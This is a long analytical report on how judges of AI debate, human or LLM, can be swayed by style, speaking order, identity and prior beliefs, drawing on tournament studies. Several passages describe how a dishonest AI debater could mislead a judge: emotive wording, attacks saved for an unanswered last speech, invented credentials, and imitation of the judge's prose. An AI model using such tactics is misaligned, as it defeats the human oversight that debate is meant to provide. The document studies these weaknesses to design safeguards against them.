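The screening kept only debates in which at least one model changed its judgment, so these results cannot show how often an ordinary long speech misleads an LLM judge. Many debates could have passed because of a single easily swayed model. However, one of the longer versions swayed three models, more than the screen required. The contrast between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the quarterback story also suggests that the choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of style, at least in a single case.

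Debaters can also discover such weaknesses without instructions, as the trained critics did when they started using bold type and emotive language. Neither Kenton's team nor Wells's measured how many verdicts the style alone had changed, because the critics' accusations changed along with their wording. An experiment like the detective study, with trained debaters and an unscreened set of speeches, would measure this.

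### Length limits and written transcripts

Word limits are easy to enforce, and in the training runs of Kenton and colleagues they stopped critics from winning just by writing more.

Tournaments usually limit speaking time rather than word count, so debaters can say more by talking faster. In an eight-minute speech, a debater who speaks at 150 words a minute gets 1,200 words, and one who speaks at 300 gets 2,400. The time limit probably helped produce the very fast speech that outsiders find strange. A written debate can remove this advantage by limiting the number of words.

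But a length limit has drawbacks. Hume's account of ever denser speeches suggests that debaters pack more in when material counts and space is short. In the detective debates, a strict limit would have kept out the additional reason in the longer speeches, but it would not have removed the jargon or the fallacies. A limit may also hurt the honest side when the truth takes longer to explain than the error. Experimenters could test for this by checking whether judge accuracy on complicated questions falls as the limit gets tighter.

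Written transcripts hide a speaker's delivery and let judges go back to check what someone said. But they cannot remove the effects that Liu and colleagues measured, which all occurred in writing. For the public debates, Wang and colleagues could still predict 72% of the winners from the transcripts after removing applause and laughter, so the transcripts contained much of whatever moved those audiences.

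None of this measures how much a judge would gain by reading a transcript instead of watching a live round. A direct test would give some judges a recording and others a transcript of the same debate, then compare their verdicts. If the debates were on questions with known answers, the comparison would also show whether voice and manner help judges catch false claims or distract them. The choice between recording and transcript hardly arises when the debaters are AIs that produce text.

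### Scoring rubrics

A rubric asks judges to rate evidence and logic separately, in the hope that they will not mistake fluent prose for either. Many tournament ballots already work this way. But the halo effect that Burgoon found suggests that separate scores do not guarantee independent judgments, because judges who like a speaker tend to give high marks in every category.

Someone must also decide how much each category on the ballot counts. In the National Speech & Debate Association's *World Schools Debate* ballot, the score for each speech combines style, content and strategy, and the team with more points wins. Other ballots have let judges vote for the team with fewer points. Judges who do so sometimes explain that one category, such as analysis, mattered far more than the others, though the total weighted them all equally.

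Whether judges give itemised scores or an overall impression can change who wins. *The Nature of the Soul*, a study of how lawyers judge college mock trials, reports that adding an overall assessment to the numerical ballot would have changed the outcome of a substantial number of trials. Mock trials, like debates, have no known correct winner, so this finding can't show which method picks the better side.

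The detective experiment accidentally tested a scoring rubric. Liu and colleagues adapted the rubric from Public Forum, an American debate format, and had an LLM score both sides of every debate out of five for each of written clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. They regenerated any debate in which either side scored below 27 out of 30, the bottom of the band labelled "excellent". So every speech in the study came from a side that had passed, including the speeches that the researchers had deliberately filled with straw men and false dilemmas.

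This could happen partly because a side with full marks in the other five categories needed only two points out of five for argumentation, so polite, clear and well-organised speeches could make up for bad logic. An AI debate rubric could avoid this by setting a minimum score for logic and evidence, or by leaving style out of the score, but the LLM would still have to recognise the fallacy.

Liu and colleagues recommend trying rubrics that have judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a winner, but they did not test this. They cite work on courtroom judges by Guthrie and colleagues, and report that checklists and structured deliberation have reduced the variation between judges' decisions. Less variation does not necessarily mean less bias, because judges who all mistake jargon for rigour would also agree with each other.

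### Notes and checkable evidence

The National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate* describes the argument-by-argument notes familiar from policy debate (the "flow") as common practice, but gives no evidence that they make verdicts less sensitive to style.

Notes organised by argument could plausibly help a judge look past presentation, because a point repeated four times takes up one line and a dramatic accusation is recorded only as the claim it contains. But such notes can also favour the debater who makes the most arguments. If the judge treats every unanswered line as a point won, a dishonest debater can make ten weak claims and wait for the opponent to miss one. In AI debate, limiting the number of separate claims might work better than notes alone, though both would need testing.

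The remaining remedy is to direct judges to evidence they can check. In the detective study, readers who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% (86 of 186) for those who gave other reasons. Directing judges to such evidence may not produce as large a benefit, because the researchers did not tell readers what to look for. The readers chose their own reasons, and the stories differed in the evidence they offered.

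Of the 56 readers who cited physical evidence, 53 had read one of the two easiest stories. Within those two stories, readers who cited physical evidence were still right 77% of the time, compared with 61% for the others (calculated from the paper's counts), so the gap falls from 31 points to 16. The remaining gap comes entirely from the necklace story, where the heel marks happened to point to the thief.

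Checking quotations or facts would not have caught the altered speeches, because they drew on facts from the stories and differed mainly in how they selected, arranged and interpreted them. Verified quotations, such as those Michael and colleagues used, protect a judge against made-up evidence. When the facts are true but misleading, the judge also has to know which ones matter, and the honest debater has to explain that.

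To test fairly whether directing judges' attention makes them more accurate, researchers would tell one group of judges to look for physical evidence, give another group no such advice, and include stories in which the physical evidence points to the wrong person. Liu and colleagues call for further investigation along these lines and note that their result does not establish that such guidance would improve accuracy.

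## Setting sides and speaking order

A judge who ignores style can still favour a debater because of its side, which may have the easier case, or its position in the speaking order. Tournaments spread these advantages among debaters over many rounds and restrict what the last speakers may say.

### How tournaments share out positions

In American "switch-side" debating, each team argues the affirmative and the negative in equal numbers of preliminary rounds. At the world university championship, the draw rotates teams as evenly as possible through four positions: Opening Government and Closing Government, which argue for the motion, and Opening Opposition and Closing Opposition, which argue against it. With nine rounds, even a perfect rotation gives every team one position three times and each of the others twice.

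Rotating sides makes a tournament fairer overall, but each round is still as unequal as before. A team that loses because it drew the weaker side can recover in other rounds. An AI debate may produce only one verdict on a question, so its designer has to address the imbalance within that question.

Policy debate does some of this within the round. The switch in speaking order before the rebuttals gives the affirmative the last speech but the negative two speeches in a row. In the high school format, those two speeches total 13 minutes, with only a cross-examination between them, and the next affirmative speaker has five minutes to answer them. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by a former debater, acknowledges that this makes the first affirmative rebuttal demanding.

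Like policy debate, other formats ban new arguments at the end, which protects the side that cannot reply. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele write that in British Parliamentary debate, the last speaker on each side sums up the whole debate and adds no new arguments. *Parliamentary Debate*, a guide from the school debating society Andover Philo, also bans new arguments in the government's three-minute closing speech. Speakers may still answer points already made, so the judge has to decide whether a late remark is a new argument or a new reply to an old one.

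### Results by side and position

WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) gives the average team points for each position in nine preliminary rounds of the world university championship. Each round had 64 debates, for a total of 576. If position made no difference, every average would be close to 1.5.

| Position | Speaking slots | Average over nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Opening Government | 1st and 3rd | 1.48 |
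| Opening Opposition | 2nd and 4th | 1.75 |
| Closing Government | 5th and 7th | 1.32 |
| Closing Opposition | 6th and 8th | 1.45 |

The teams that spoke first and last both scored slightly below average, so these judges showed no general preference for speaking first or last. However, the opening teams outscored the closing teams in eight of the nine rounds. This gap could arise without any judge bias, because a closing team has to find new material after two other teams have used the obvious arguments.

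Comparing motions helps to distinguish an unbalanced motion from a preference for a speaking position. The speaking order was the same in every round, so a preference for one position should appear in all nine, whereas an unbalanced motion affects only its own round. In the round on whether Taiwan should pursue friendlier ties with China, Opposition teams averaged 1.92 points and Government teams 1.08. Government teams outscored Opposition teams on three other motions, including one about favouring renters over home owners. The Opposition's overall lead, 1.60 to 1.40, may therefore come largely from the organisers' choice of motions.

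The favoured side also varied by motion in two-team debates at the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC). WSDC's *Motion Statistics* (2025) records 18 Opposition wins and 10 Proposition wins on whether Panama should give up the US dollar, but 19 Proposition wins and 10 Opposition wins on a motion opposing celebrity feuds. Each motion had fewer than 30 debates, so chance could account for much of the difference. The organisers' test rates the Panama motion as unbalanced only "at 50% level", which is very weak evidence of imbalance.

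Debaters' choices before a round can also suggest whether a motion is unbalanced. At the 2023 Asian championship in Malaysia, teams could veto motions they did not want to debate. Malaysia UADC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) shows 24 Government vetoes and 8 Opposition vetoes on a motion about teaching pre-colonial history. Government teams then lost 14 of the 22 debates on it. Teams cast their vetoes before any judge had heard a speech, so the lopsided count suggests that the motion itself was unbalanced. But debaters do not foresee every imbalance. On a motion about Western universities, vetoes split 22 to 20, yet the Opposition won 13 of 18 debates.

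The Canadian parliamentary format gives the government team both the first and the last speech. In the Monash Debating Review, Paul-Erik Veel analysed 188 rounds from a 2006 tournament at McGill University and found that the government team won 43.6% of them. Debaters had long complained that the government's three-minute closing speech was too short to answer the ten-minute opposition speech before it.

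Veel found no significant difference between the sides after adjusting for team strength, school reputation and the speech times that teams chose. However, about two-thirds of government teams had moved a minute from their opening speech to their closing one, and these teams did worse. This makes the finding less reassuring, because the adjusted comparison describes the minority of government teams that did not move the minute.

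Veel's simplest model adjusts only for team strength. Its coefficients imply that a government team would win about 44% of debates against equally strong opponents, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 52%. The data are therefore compatible with no disadvantage or with a serious one. They also don't support the idea that a longer final speech helps, although the teams that shortened their opening may have had thin cases.

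A larger study, *Judging Bias in Competitive Academic Debate* (Henson and Dorasil, 2014), did find evidence of side bias after allowing for the quality of the teams. It examined rounds from 2004 to 2009 at the Tournament of Champions, an American high school event. An advantage for one side may still come from the topics instead of the judges.

An unbalanced motion is a defect in a tournament, where equally good teams should have equal chances. AI debate, however, relies on the side arguing for the true answer having an advantage. Its designers should therefore try to remove the effect of speaking order, but not to make each side win half the time.

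### Conflicting results from AI debate

AI debates can be sequential or simultaneous. In a sequential debate, the second debater sees the first debater's new speech before writing its own and has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, each debater writes its speech without seeing the other's speech for that round.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that sequential debates favoured the second debater. The study used 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no answer key. Four language models debated each other in six pairings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. Each pairing debated every question twice, with a different model opening each time, which made 290 debates per pairing. If speaking order had no effect, the second debater would win about 145 of these, and would win more than 162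 only about 2% of the time. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain.

Part of this advantage may come from the sides that the second debaters defended. The opening debater chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with its own, and models often switched sides to please that judge. The actual judge had no such views. Openers may therefore often have picked the less convincing side and left the more convincing one to their opponents. Reversing the order did not always correct this, because when both models chose the same side, that side opened both debates. The sides clearly mattered, since the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed 86% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing.

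*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports that two older LLM judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also tended to favour the side that spoke last and the response listed second in the prompt. The labels given to the two sides could sway them too, especially labels that suggested numbers or a sequence. Reversing the order of the speeches may therefore leave a bias in place if the honest debater is always called "1".

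Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern among readers of their detective debates. Readers named the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first (179 readers) and 41% of the time when it spoke second (190 readers). The gap was wider in the plain debates, where 75% of readers named the culprit when the honest side spoke first (32 readers) and 32% did when it spoke second (40 readers).

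However, the experiment had only four stories, and the speaking order for each story never changed. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The questionnaire and a reader's comment indicate that the honest side spoke first in the stories about the quarterback and the necklace, which were the two that readers found easiest. The 22-point gap could reflect speaking order, the difficulty of the stories, or both.

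Liu and colleagues reported a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a gap, but that calculation treats the readers as independent and does not account for how few stories there were. If the researchers had drawn lots to decide which two of the four stories would open with the honest side, they would have picked the two easiest one time in six. The stories probably did differ in difficulty, because Liu and colleagues chose as the false suspect whichever innocent character readers of the original mystery had blamed most, and some of those characters must have been more tempting than others. Solving this problem would require running all four stories in both orders, not recruiting more readers.

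The two experiments differed in their judges, questions and formats, so both results could be right. An LLM may favour the last argument it reads, while a person may hold on to the first explanation of a crime. But each result also has a plausible explanation unrelated to order, so neither is a sound basis for deciding who should speak first. It is safer to assume the judge has some preference and design the debate to cancel it.

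### Judging each debate in both orders

The standard remedy has four steps:

1. The debaters hold a simultaneous debate.
2. Software assembles two transcripts from the same speeches. One puts the honest debater first in every round and the other puts it second. The labels swap too.
3. An LLM judge reads each transcript with no memory of the other. With human judges, different people read the two versions.
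4. The experimenter averages the two verdicts or discards debates on which they disagree.

Carro and colleagues followed this approach in their simultaneous debates, so the 12 debates on each question gave 24 verdicts. They could not do the same with sequential debates, because a reply would then appear before the speech it answered. The nearest substitute is to hold a new debate with the other model opening, but this produces new speeches, so the verdict may change because of the arguments rather than the speaking order.

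As a hypothetical example, suppose that speaking first adds ten percentage points to a debater's chance of winning, and that a judge without this bias would choose the honest debater in 60 of 100 debates. The biased judge chooses the honest debater 70 times when it speaks first and 50 times when it speaks second. If the judge makes no random errors, the honest debater wins 50 debates in either order, the dishonest debater wins 30 in either order, and whoever speaks first wins the remaining 20.

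| Procedure | Debates with a verdict | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater always first | 100 | 70% |
| Honest debater always second | 100 | 50% |
| Both orders, verdicts averaged | 100 | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreements discarded | 80 | 62.5% |

Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the ten-point advantage and gives each debater half a win in the 20 debates that depended on order. Judging both orders shows which debates those are. Assigning the order at random would also give 60% accuracy over many debates, but whoever spoke first would still win each of those 20.

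Discarding the questions on which the two verdicts disagree raises accuracy to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The improvement comes from answering fewer questions, and the debaters were probably most evenly matched on the ones left unanswered. Reporting only the 62.5% would make the judge look better than it is on hard questions. Real judges also make random errors, so some of the disagreements will be unrelated to order.

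The judge's decisions are still wrong in the 30 debates that the dishonest debater won in both orders. If the debater won them with jargon or a misleading selection of facts, it will win again from the other position.

### Points saved for the last speech

Swapping changes where a speech appears in the transcript but does not give anyone a chance to answer it. If a critic saves its attack for the final speech, as critics did in the study by Wells and colleagues, the attack would still be unanswered if it were moved to the start of the transcript. The two debaters also cannot exchange places, because one has to propose a solution before the other can criticise it.

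Simultaneous turns do not solve this problem either, because both debaters can save their strongest claim for the final round, leaving the judge with two claims that have not been challenged. This should help the dishonest debater more, since a false claim is less likely than a true one to survive a good reply.

In the discussion under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky proposed two ways to discourage late surprises. In a debate made of complete texts, each side would have to set out its whole case in its first speech. Later speeches could add arguments only in direct reply to something new, and the judge would be prompted or trained to ignore any others. A critic could not wait until its last speech to point out an error it could have raised in its first.

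The other proposal, which Elasky took from earlier work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, suits debates that follow one line of argument at a time. Either debater can give up some of its reward to add another round. If both want one, a random draw decides which of them gives up the reward. An honest debater that hears an outrageous claim in the last speech can then request a round to refute it, so saving the claim for the end gains the opponent little.

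Elasky reported no tests of either idea. The ban on late arguments works only if the judge can recognise a new argument, and a judge weak enough to need help from a debate may fail at that too. The ban would also stop an honest critic from pointing out a real error that it noticed only on a second reading. Buying another round avoids both problems, because the late point stays in the debate and the opponent gets to answer it.

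## Speaker gender, language, region and institution

Debaters keep their gender, accent and university whichever side they argue, so rotating positions cannot cancel a judge's reaction to those traits. AI debaters that exchange text have no gender or accent, but the tournament studies are still useful, mainly because they show how hard it is to distinguish judge bias from real differences between debaters.

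### The gender gap

In *Men Outspeak Women*, Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from the European university championships of 2001 to 2013 and the world university championship of 2013. Men scored an average of 1.2 points more per round than women. This gap is small for one speech, but it adds up to almost 11 points over nine rounds.

The gap between men's and women's scores also varied a good deal. Women outscored men at the European championships of 2002 and 2003. In teams of one man and one woman, men scored only 0.2 points more than their teammates. On nine motions related to gender, women scored 0.6 points above their tournament average, perhaps because they knew more about the subject or because judges gave them more credit for the same arguments.

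Researchers have looked for similar gaps in other competitions. *Words Matter?* (Nguyễn, 2021) covers 39,168 scores from later European and world championships. *Differences in Success and Participation Rates Based on Sex in Academic Debate* (Trice, 2001) covers 12 American college tournaments in policy debate, where men outnumbered women by about three to one. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* covers 89 tournaments in a one-on-one format. *Gender Bias in High School Congressional Debate Scores* (Myles, 2020) uses score sheets from Ohio contests in which students debated as if in a legislature.

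| Study | Competitions | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Pierson | European championships 2001–2013, world championship 2013 | 1.2 points lower per round |
| Nguyễn | European and world championships, 2015–2018 | 0.056 standard deviations lower |
| Trice | US college policy debate, 1996–2000 | Won 46.3% of debates, against 53.7% for men |
| Victory Briefs | US high school Lincoln-Douglas, 2011–2016 | 3.7 percentage points fewer wins in preliminary rounds |
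| Myles | Ohio congressional debate, 2013–2020 | No significant difference |

The gender gap in Nguyễn's data is tiny. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 48% of the time.

Myles found that 31.3% of girls and 32.6% of boys in Ohio had high scores, and the shares with low scores were just as close. But Crowley (2022) found that girls in congressional debate were less likely than boys to reach elimination and final rounds. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a difference too small to show up in broad score bands can still affect who advances, and Myles studied only one state. In Lincoln-Douglas debate, the gap was also much wider in elimination rounds, at 12 percentage points.

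### Other explanations for the gap

More experienced debaters get better scores, and men tend to have more experience. Pierson found that debaters scored about 1.8 points more per round for each previous European championship they had attended, and that men were 17% more likely than women to return for another. Differences in experience explained some of the gender gap in scores, but a large part remained unexplained. Attendance at one annual event is a crude measure of experience, so experience may explain more of the gap than this estimate suggests.

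The Lincoln-Douglas data show a similar pattern. Adjusting for graduation year reduced the gap only from 3.8 to 3.5 percentage points. Among students due to graduate in 2016 who had debated in their second year of high school, girls were about 2.5 percentage points less likely than boys to debate in their third year.

Hyde and Kay, in *Are you experienced*, argue that men who debate through several degrees take team places and knockout spots that would have encouraged younger women to stay. In their survey, 61% of respondents felt less likely to succeed at international tournaments because of their gender. The respondents came from a small private Facebook group for women debaters, so the figure may not apply to women debaters generally. If unfair results also drive women out, biased judging is partly why they have less experience, and an analysis that adjusts for experience will hide some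 of the bias.

In team formats, a speaker's results also depend on their partner. Trice recounts a 1968 study by Hensley and Strother in which mixed teams did better than both all-male and all-female teams. Hensley and Strother suggested that coaches might have been pairing women only with their best male debaters. Lincoln-Douglas debaters have no partners, so partner strength cannot explain the gender gap there.

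The size of the gap also depends on how tournaments pair opponents. Victory Briefs found a gap of 5.7 percentage points in rounds 1 and 2, when pairings are usually random, and about half that in rounds 3 to 6, when debaters meet opponents with similar records. Either inexperience or biased judging would produce this pattern, because girls who lost early for either reason would then face easier opponents. A gap of about 3 points remained in the first two rounds after controlling for school and division, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

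Men and women may also give different speeches. Nguyễn analysed transcripts of 1,517 speeches from major university tournaments between 2008 and 2018. Women used more hedges ("sort of", "perhaps"), more fillers such as "um" and more personal pronouns, and scored 0.16 standard deviations lower. Nguyễn found little sign that judges penalised the same wording more heavily in women than in men, and attributed the gap mainly to differences in the speeches. But Nguyễn accepted that standards of good speaking may have evolved to reward what men tend to do more.

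This explanation is more relevant to AI debate than the gender gap, because written debates can contain hedges too. If judges mark hedging down, they penalise an honest debater whose true answer is uncertain. But the evidence on hedging is mixed. In the public debates Wang and colleagues analysed, hedges appeared with both strong and weak topics.

### Skewed rankings from fair judges

Unequal results can appear even when every judge is fair. *Summary for Debaters* reports an analysis of 337 British Parliamentary tournaments from 2020 to 2024 and simulations with unbiased judges. In the simulations, ranking by team points put strong teams too low and weak teams too high. At an event like the 2024 world championship, a team whose speakers deserved an average of 79.5 points would wrongly miss the knockout rounds more than 40% of the time.

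Part of the reason is that winning teams move into harder rooms, where even an excellent performance may earn only one or two team points, while losing teams move into easier rooms, where a mediocre performance may earn three. Luck also affects the draw and judges' verdicts, and one team point can move a team many places in the ranking.

This can make fair speaker points look biased. Suppose teams with English as a second language deserve to finish 200th on average. They average 200th on speaker points but 190th on team points. Anyone who trusts the team points will conclude that judges marked these speakers down for their English.

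*Punished for Doing Well*, the paper on the simulations, describes a correction for this effect. Relative to team points, the corrected speaker points showed essentially no bias against teams who speak English as a second language or teams without an established reputation. The remaining difference was seldom more than one speaker point over a whole tournament.

The analysis found no language bias when it compared speaker points with team rankings, but this does not rule out such bias, because the same judges produce both measures. Speaker points have to agree with the ranking of the teams, so a judge who reacts badly to an accent may lower both, and comparing them would not reveal the bias. The analysis also found no bias when it compared speaker points with results in the knockout rounds, but the judges there hear the same accents and may react the same way.

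Debaters' own accounts are less reassuring. The 2013 editorial in the Monash Debating Review refers to "widespread experiences of language and racial discrimination" in introducing a group of articles that includes a study by Gemma Buckley and Melanie Tedja. These experiences may not involve scores, so both findings could be right.

### Studies that isolate the judge

The cleanest test of bias would give judges identical speeches and change only the apparent identity of the speaker. Pierson called for such experiments, but tournament researchers have mostly relied on the random assignment of judges. If chance decides whether a woman gets a male or a female judge, the women judged by men and the women judged by women should have similar experience and preparation on average.

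In a 2009 Monash Debating Review article, Steven Kryger used this method to study a Yale tournament for Connecticut high school students. In the first round, 18 women and 24 men judged 162 debaters. Male judges gave both girls and boys about a quarter of a point more than female judges did, so neither group of judges favoured its own gender.

After adjusting for experience, Kryger found that among debaters who had lost their first debate, girls scored 1.03 points more in the second round with a male judge than with a female one, while boys scored about the same with either. Kryger suggested that male judges were being paternalistic or that female judges were acting as gatekeepers. But the comparison involved only 71 debaters and perhaps 18 judges, and Kryger acknowledged that a couple of unusually strict or generous judges could have produced the difference.

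Kryger's figures for this group are also inconsistent. The table of average scores shows boys scoring 0.62 points higher with a male judge and girls 0.90 points higher, which suggests that male judges were more generous to both. A regression without adjustments should reproduce those averages, as it does for the first round, but here it gives quite different results, so the first-round result is more trustworthy.

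Nguyễn had far more data, with 4,896 judging panels from eight championships. Software assigned the judges at random after accounting for their experience and conflicts of interest. The gap between male and female speakers was about the same whether a man or a woman chaired the panel. Female chairs gave slightly lower scores to everyone, and panels with more women treated female speakers no differently than other panels did.

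The one exception was that panels chaired by men with a record of success at these championships gave higher scores to men but not to women, even after Nguyễn adjusted for each speaker's usual level. This may be real favouritism, but Nguyễn compared many combinations of judges and speakers, so one positive result could also be chance. Two smaller studies, the transcript sample and a study of college debates by Bruschke and Johnson (1994), which Trice reviews, had suggested that female judges were harsher on women. The larger data set did not confirm this.

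Random assignment can reveal a difference between two groups of judges, but not a bias that both groups share. If male and female judges all took half a point off every woman's speech, Nguyễn and Kryger would have found no difference between the two groups of judges.

Comparing speakers within the same room does not solve this problem. Nguyễn found that the gender gap disappeared in this comparison because women were more often in weaker rooms. They may have been there because they performed slightly worse in earlier rounds. Biased verdicts could also have put women in weaker rooms than they deserved, where judges then gave their stronger speeches the same marks as men's weaker ones.

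Other studies isolate the judge's effect less well. Victory Briefs followed the same debaters from round to round and found that girls did no better with a female judge, but cautioned against a causal reading. Trice found no link between a judge's sex and a debater's win-loss record, but the test was very unlikely to detect one because the record covered all eight rounds and the judge had decided only one of them.

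Pierson looked for gender bias in individual judges by comparing their scores with those other judges gave the same speakers. No judge's gender difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. But 20% of judges at the European championship and 17% at the world championship showed a difference large enough that chance should produce it in only about 5% of judges. Among 17 judges who attended both events, those who favoured one gender at one event tended to favour it at the other.

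These figures suggest that some judges lean towards men and others towards women. These leanings partly cancel out across a panel, and they explain the overall gap only if more judges lean towards men than towards women. Pierson considered the evidence for judge bias much weaker than the evidence for the gap, and that seems true of the later work too.

### Home regions and famous schools

Evidence that judges favour teams from their own region is more striking, though it comes from few debates. Falkenstien's *Rooting for the Home Team* examined early knockout rounds at the world championships in Manila and Berlin. Two of the four teams in each room advance, so the average team has a 50% chance of advancing.

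Independent adjudicators were judges whom the organisers selected and subsidised for their experience. In Berlin, teams advanced 21% of the time when their panel had no independent adjudicator from their region, 52% when it had one, and 60% when it had two or more. Across both championships, in rooms where one team had at least two judges of any kind from its region and another had none, the first team advanced 64% of the time and the second 20%. In Berlin, when the judges from the first team's region included two independent adjudicators, the figures were 72% and 16%.

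Falkenstien thought the pattern more likely arose because judges find familiar styles and arguments easier to follow than because they cheat deliberately. The panel may then stop discussing a team that no judge speaks up for. If judges were cheating for teams from their own region, two should be able to outvote one, but in the 26 match-ups where one team had two independent adjudicators from its region and the other had one, each side advanced exactly half the time.

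A simpler explanation is that strong debating regions produce both good teams and good judges. Falkenstien replied that low-seeded teams also did better with a judge from their own region, causing an upset 40% of the time with one and 25% without. But a difference of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.55). Organisers also chose the panels, so this was not a randomised experiment like Nguyễn's. The results justify suspicion about uneven panels, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the bias.

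A school's reputation may have a similar effect. In the Canadian data from McGill, Veel found that government teams from stronger schools won more often than their own strength predicted, and that the effect was larger for good teams. Veel suggested that judges of close rounds might give well-known schools the benefit of the doubt. However, the difference in the effect between good and weak teams is small enough to be chance, and a school's record may carry information about its debaters that their results at one tournament do not. Veel warned against treating the finding as proof of bias.

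### What AI debaters could exploit

Most of these biases pose little danger to AI debate because a text-only debater cannot trigger them. Even if the judge knew and cared who the debaters were, the harm would be limited as long as identity was unrelated to who was telling the truth.

In the simple model from earlier, identity bias has little effect on the honest debater's overall win rate when identities are assigned at random. Suppose an unbiased judge would choose the honest debater 70% of the time, and one identity adds 0.6 to a debater's log-odds of winning. If a coin toss decides which debater gets that identity, the honest debater wins 81% of debates when it has the identity and 56% when its opponent does, or about 69% overall. If the dishonest debater always has the favoured identity, the honest debater wins 56% of debates.

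A model's name is the closest counterpart to a famous school. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were sensitive even to the two sides' labels, so a well-known name could plausibly sway an LLM judge. The risk is greatest when a model always plays the same role. If a famous model is always the critic and the critic is usually wrong, any bias toward its name will mostly help false accusations.

Personas are more dangerous because a debater can invent one. An AI can begin a speech with "As a cardiologist", and if the judge defers to credentials, an honest opponent can't match that advantage without lying.

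Dialect is less of a worry because both debaters can write in whatever variety of English the judge prefers without saying anything false. An imbalance could remain if the debate depends on quoted witnesses. A judge who distrusts a witness's dialect may discount good evidence, and the debater who needs that evidence cannot rewrite the quotation.

An LLM judge might also favour text that resembles its own, much as Falkenstien's judges may have favoured a familiar style. Neither side starts with this advantage when two copies of one model debate, as in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, but when the debaters are different models, one may write more like the judge. Training could make the problem worse by rewarding debaters for imitating the judge's phrasing, although both sides could learn to do it.

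Researchers could use a version of the random-judge design to measure whether AI judges favour their own model. Suppose models A and B debate questions with known answers, taking the true side equally often, and a copy of each model judges every debate. If judge A chooses model A's side 58% of the time and judge B chooses it 50% of the time, the eight-point difference could come from one or both judges favouring their own model. It cannot come from A being the better debater, because both judges read the same speeches. As with male and female chairs, the comparison would miss any preference the two judges share, such as a liking for AI prose.

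If judge A is right much more often when model A has the true answer than when model B does, and judge B shows no such difference, then judge A's preference for model A is probably making its verdicts less accurate.

### Remedies

Nguyễn describes how the European and world championships try to keep personal ties out of judging. Judges may not judge debaters from the judges' own current or past institutions. Judges and debaters must also declare close friendships, romances and bad past experiences, and an independent committee interviews them to check that they are not trying to avoid a strict judge. These rules are sensible and fairly easy to apply, but Nguyễn did not compare tournaments with and without them, so their effect on verdicts is unknown. In AI debate, the equivalent would be to avoid using a judge from the same model family as only one of the debaters.

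The evidence for mixed panels is better, but the results depend on whether the panels mix gender or region. Adding women to panels did not change the gender gap in Nguyễn's data. Adding judges from a neglected region looks more promising. In Falkenstien's lopsided rooms, the team with no judge from its region advanced 20% of the time. The figure was 31% when the panel included a judge from the region brought by a university, and 50% when it included an experienced independent adjudicator. Less established judges may hesitate to challenge their colleagues, or their colleagues may not listen. These comparisons are between different rooms, so the teams may also have differed.

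Bias training is common, but less evidence supports it. According to *thwarting sexism in debate*, an advocacy site, many larger American tournaments require judges to complete an online course in cultural competency, while smaller ones often do not. A reasonable first test of the course would be to compare score gaps before and after tournaments introduced it. Completion rates would not show whether it works, because a judge can finish the course and score as before.

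The case for equity policies, which set rules for fair treatment at a tournament, also rests mostly on suggestions for future research. Pierson proposed checking whether the European championships of 2002 and 2003, where women outscored men, had unusual policies. Kryger proposed studying the Australian and Canadian leagues, which had some of the strongest measures. Pierson also suggested monitoring judges' scores for signs of sexism, but acknowledged that judges who know they are being monitored might overcorrect.

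Hiding the speaker's identity addresses the problem more directly. Victory Briefs took part of its method from Goldin and Rouse's (2000) study of orchestra auditions held behind a screen. A screen would not work in a live debate, because voices reveal gender and accent. A transcript would hide more, but Nguyễn's findings on hedges and pronouns suggest that some clues would remain.

Besides swapping the two sides' labels, AI debate software can easily remove model names. It can also ban claims about personal credentials or tell the judge that no debater has any. An experimenter can test whether names affect the verdict by showing a judge the same debates with the names exchanged and counting how often the verdict changes. Pierson wanted this experiment for human speakers, but it is much easier to run with text.

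Self-preference is harder to remove, because the writing itself contains clues to which model produced it. A third model could rewrite both sides in the same style, but it might also drop a hedge that made a claim true or repair a bad argument. Experimenters should have judges read the debates before and after rewriting, on questions with known answers. If the judges are less accurate after rewriting, it has removed something they needed.

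## The judge's politics and prior beliefs

Removing names from a transcript hides who the debaters are but does not change the judge's existing opinions. A judge who already believes the false answer may accept weak arguments for it and demand too much of the honest debater. Tournaments try to prevent this by telling judges to set their opinions aside and decide as an ordinary informed person would.

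### The ordinary-person rule

The manual of the World Universities Debating Championships gives a practical reason for the rule. Without a shared standard, results would depend as much on who was judging as on how well the teams debated, and teams would find it much harder to win when the judges disagreed with their side. Judges should therefore assess a policy separately from their own view of it, give little credit to bare appeals to emotion or authority, and avoid assuming any particular national or cultural background. A judge who recognises a speech as irrational rabble-rousing also should not reward it on the grounds that an ordinary voter would have fallen for it.

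Two parts of the standard still allow the judge's beliefs to influence the decision. Judges may discount a claim that is "wildly implausible", and they may credit an argument for appealing to widely shared moral intuitions. To decide what is implausible and which intuitions are widely shared, judges will probably rely on their own beliefs and those of people they know. If the whole panel holds the same view, nobody may notice that it affected the decision.

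The rule suits AI debate less well, because a judge looking for the true answer should use any correct knowledge, such as the fact that Concorde carried passengers at supersonic speed. But a false belief feels just like knowledge to the judge who holds it.

### Political bias at tournaments

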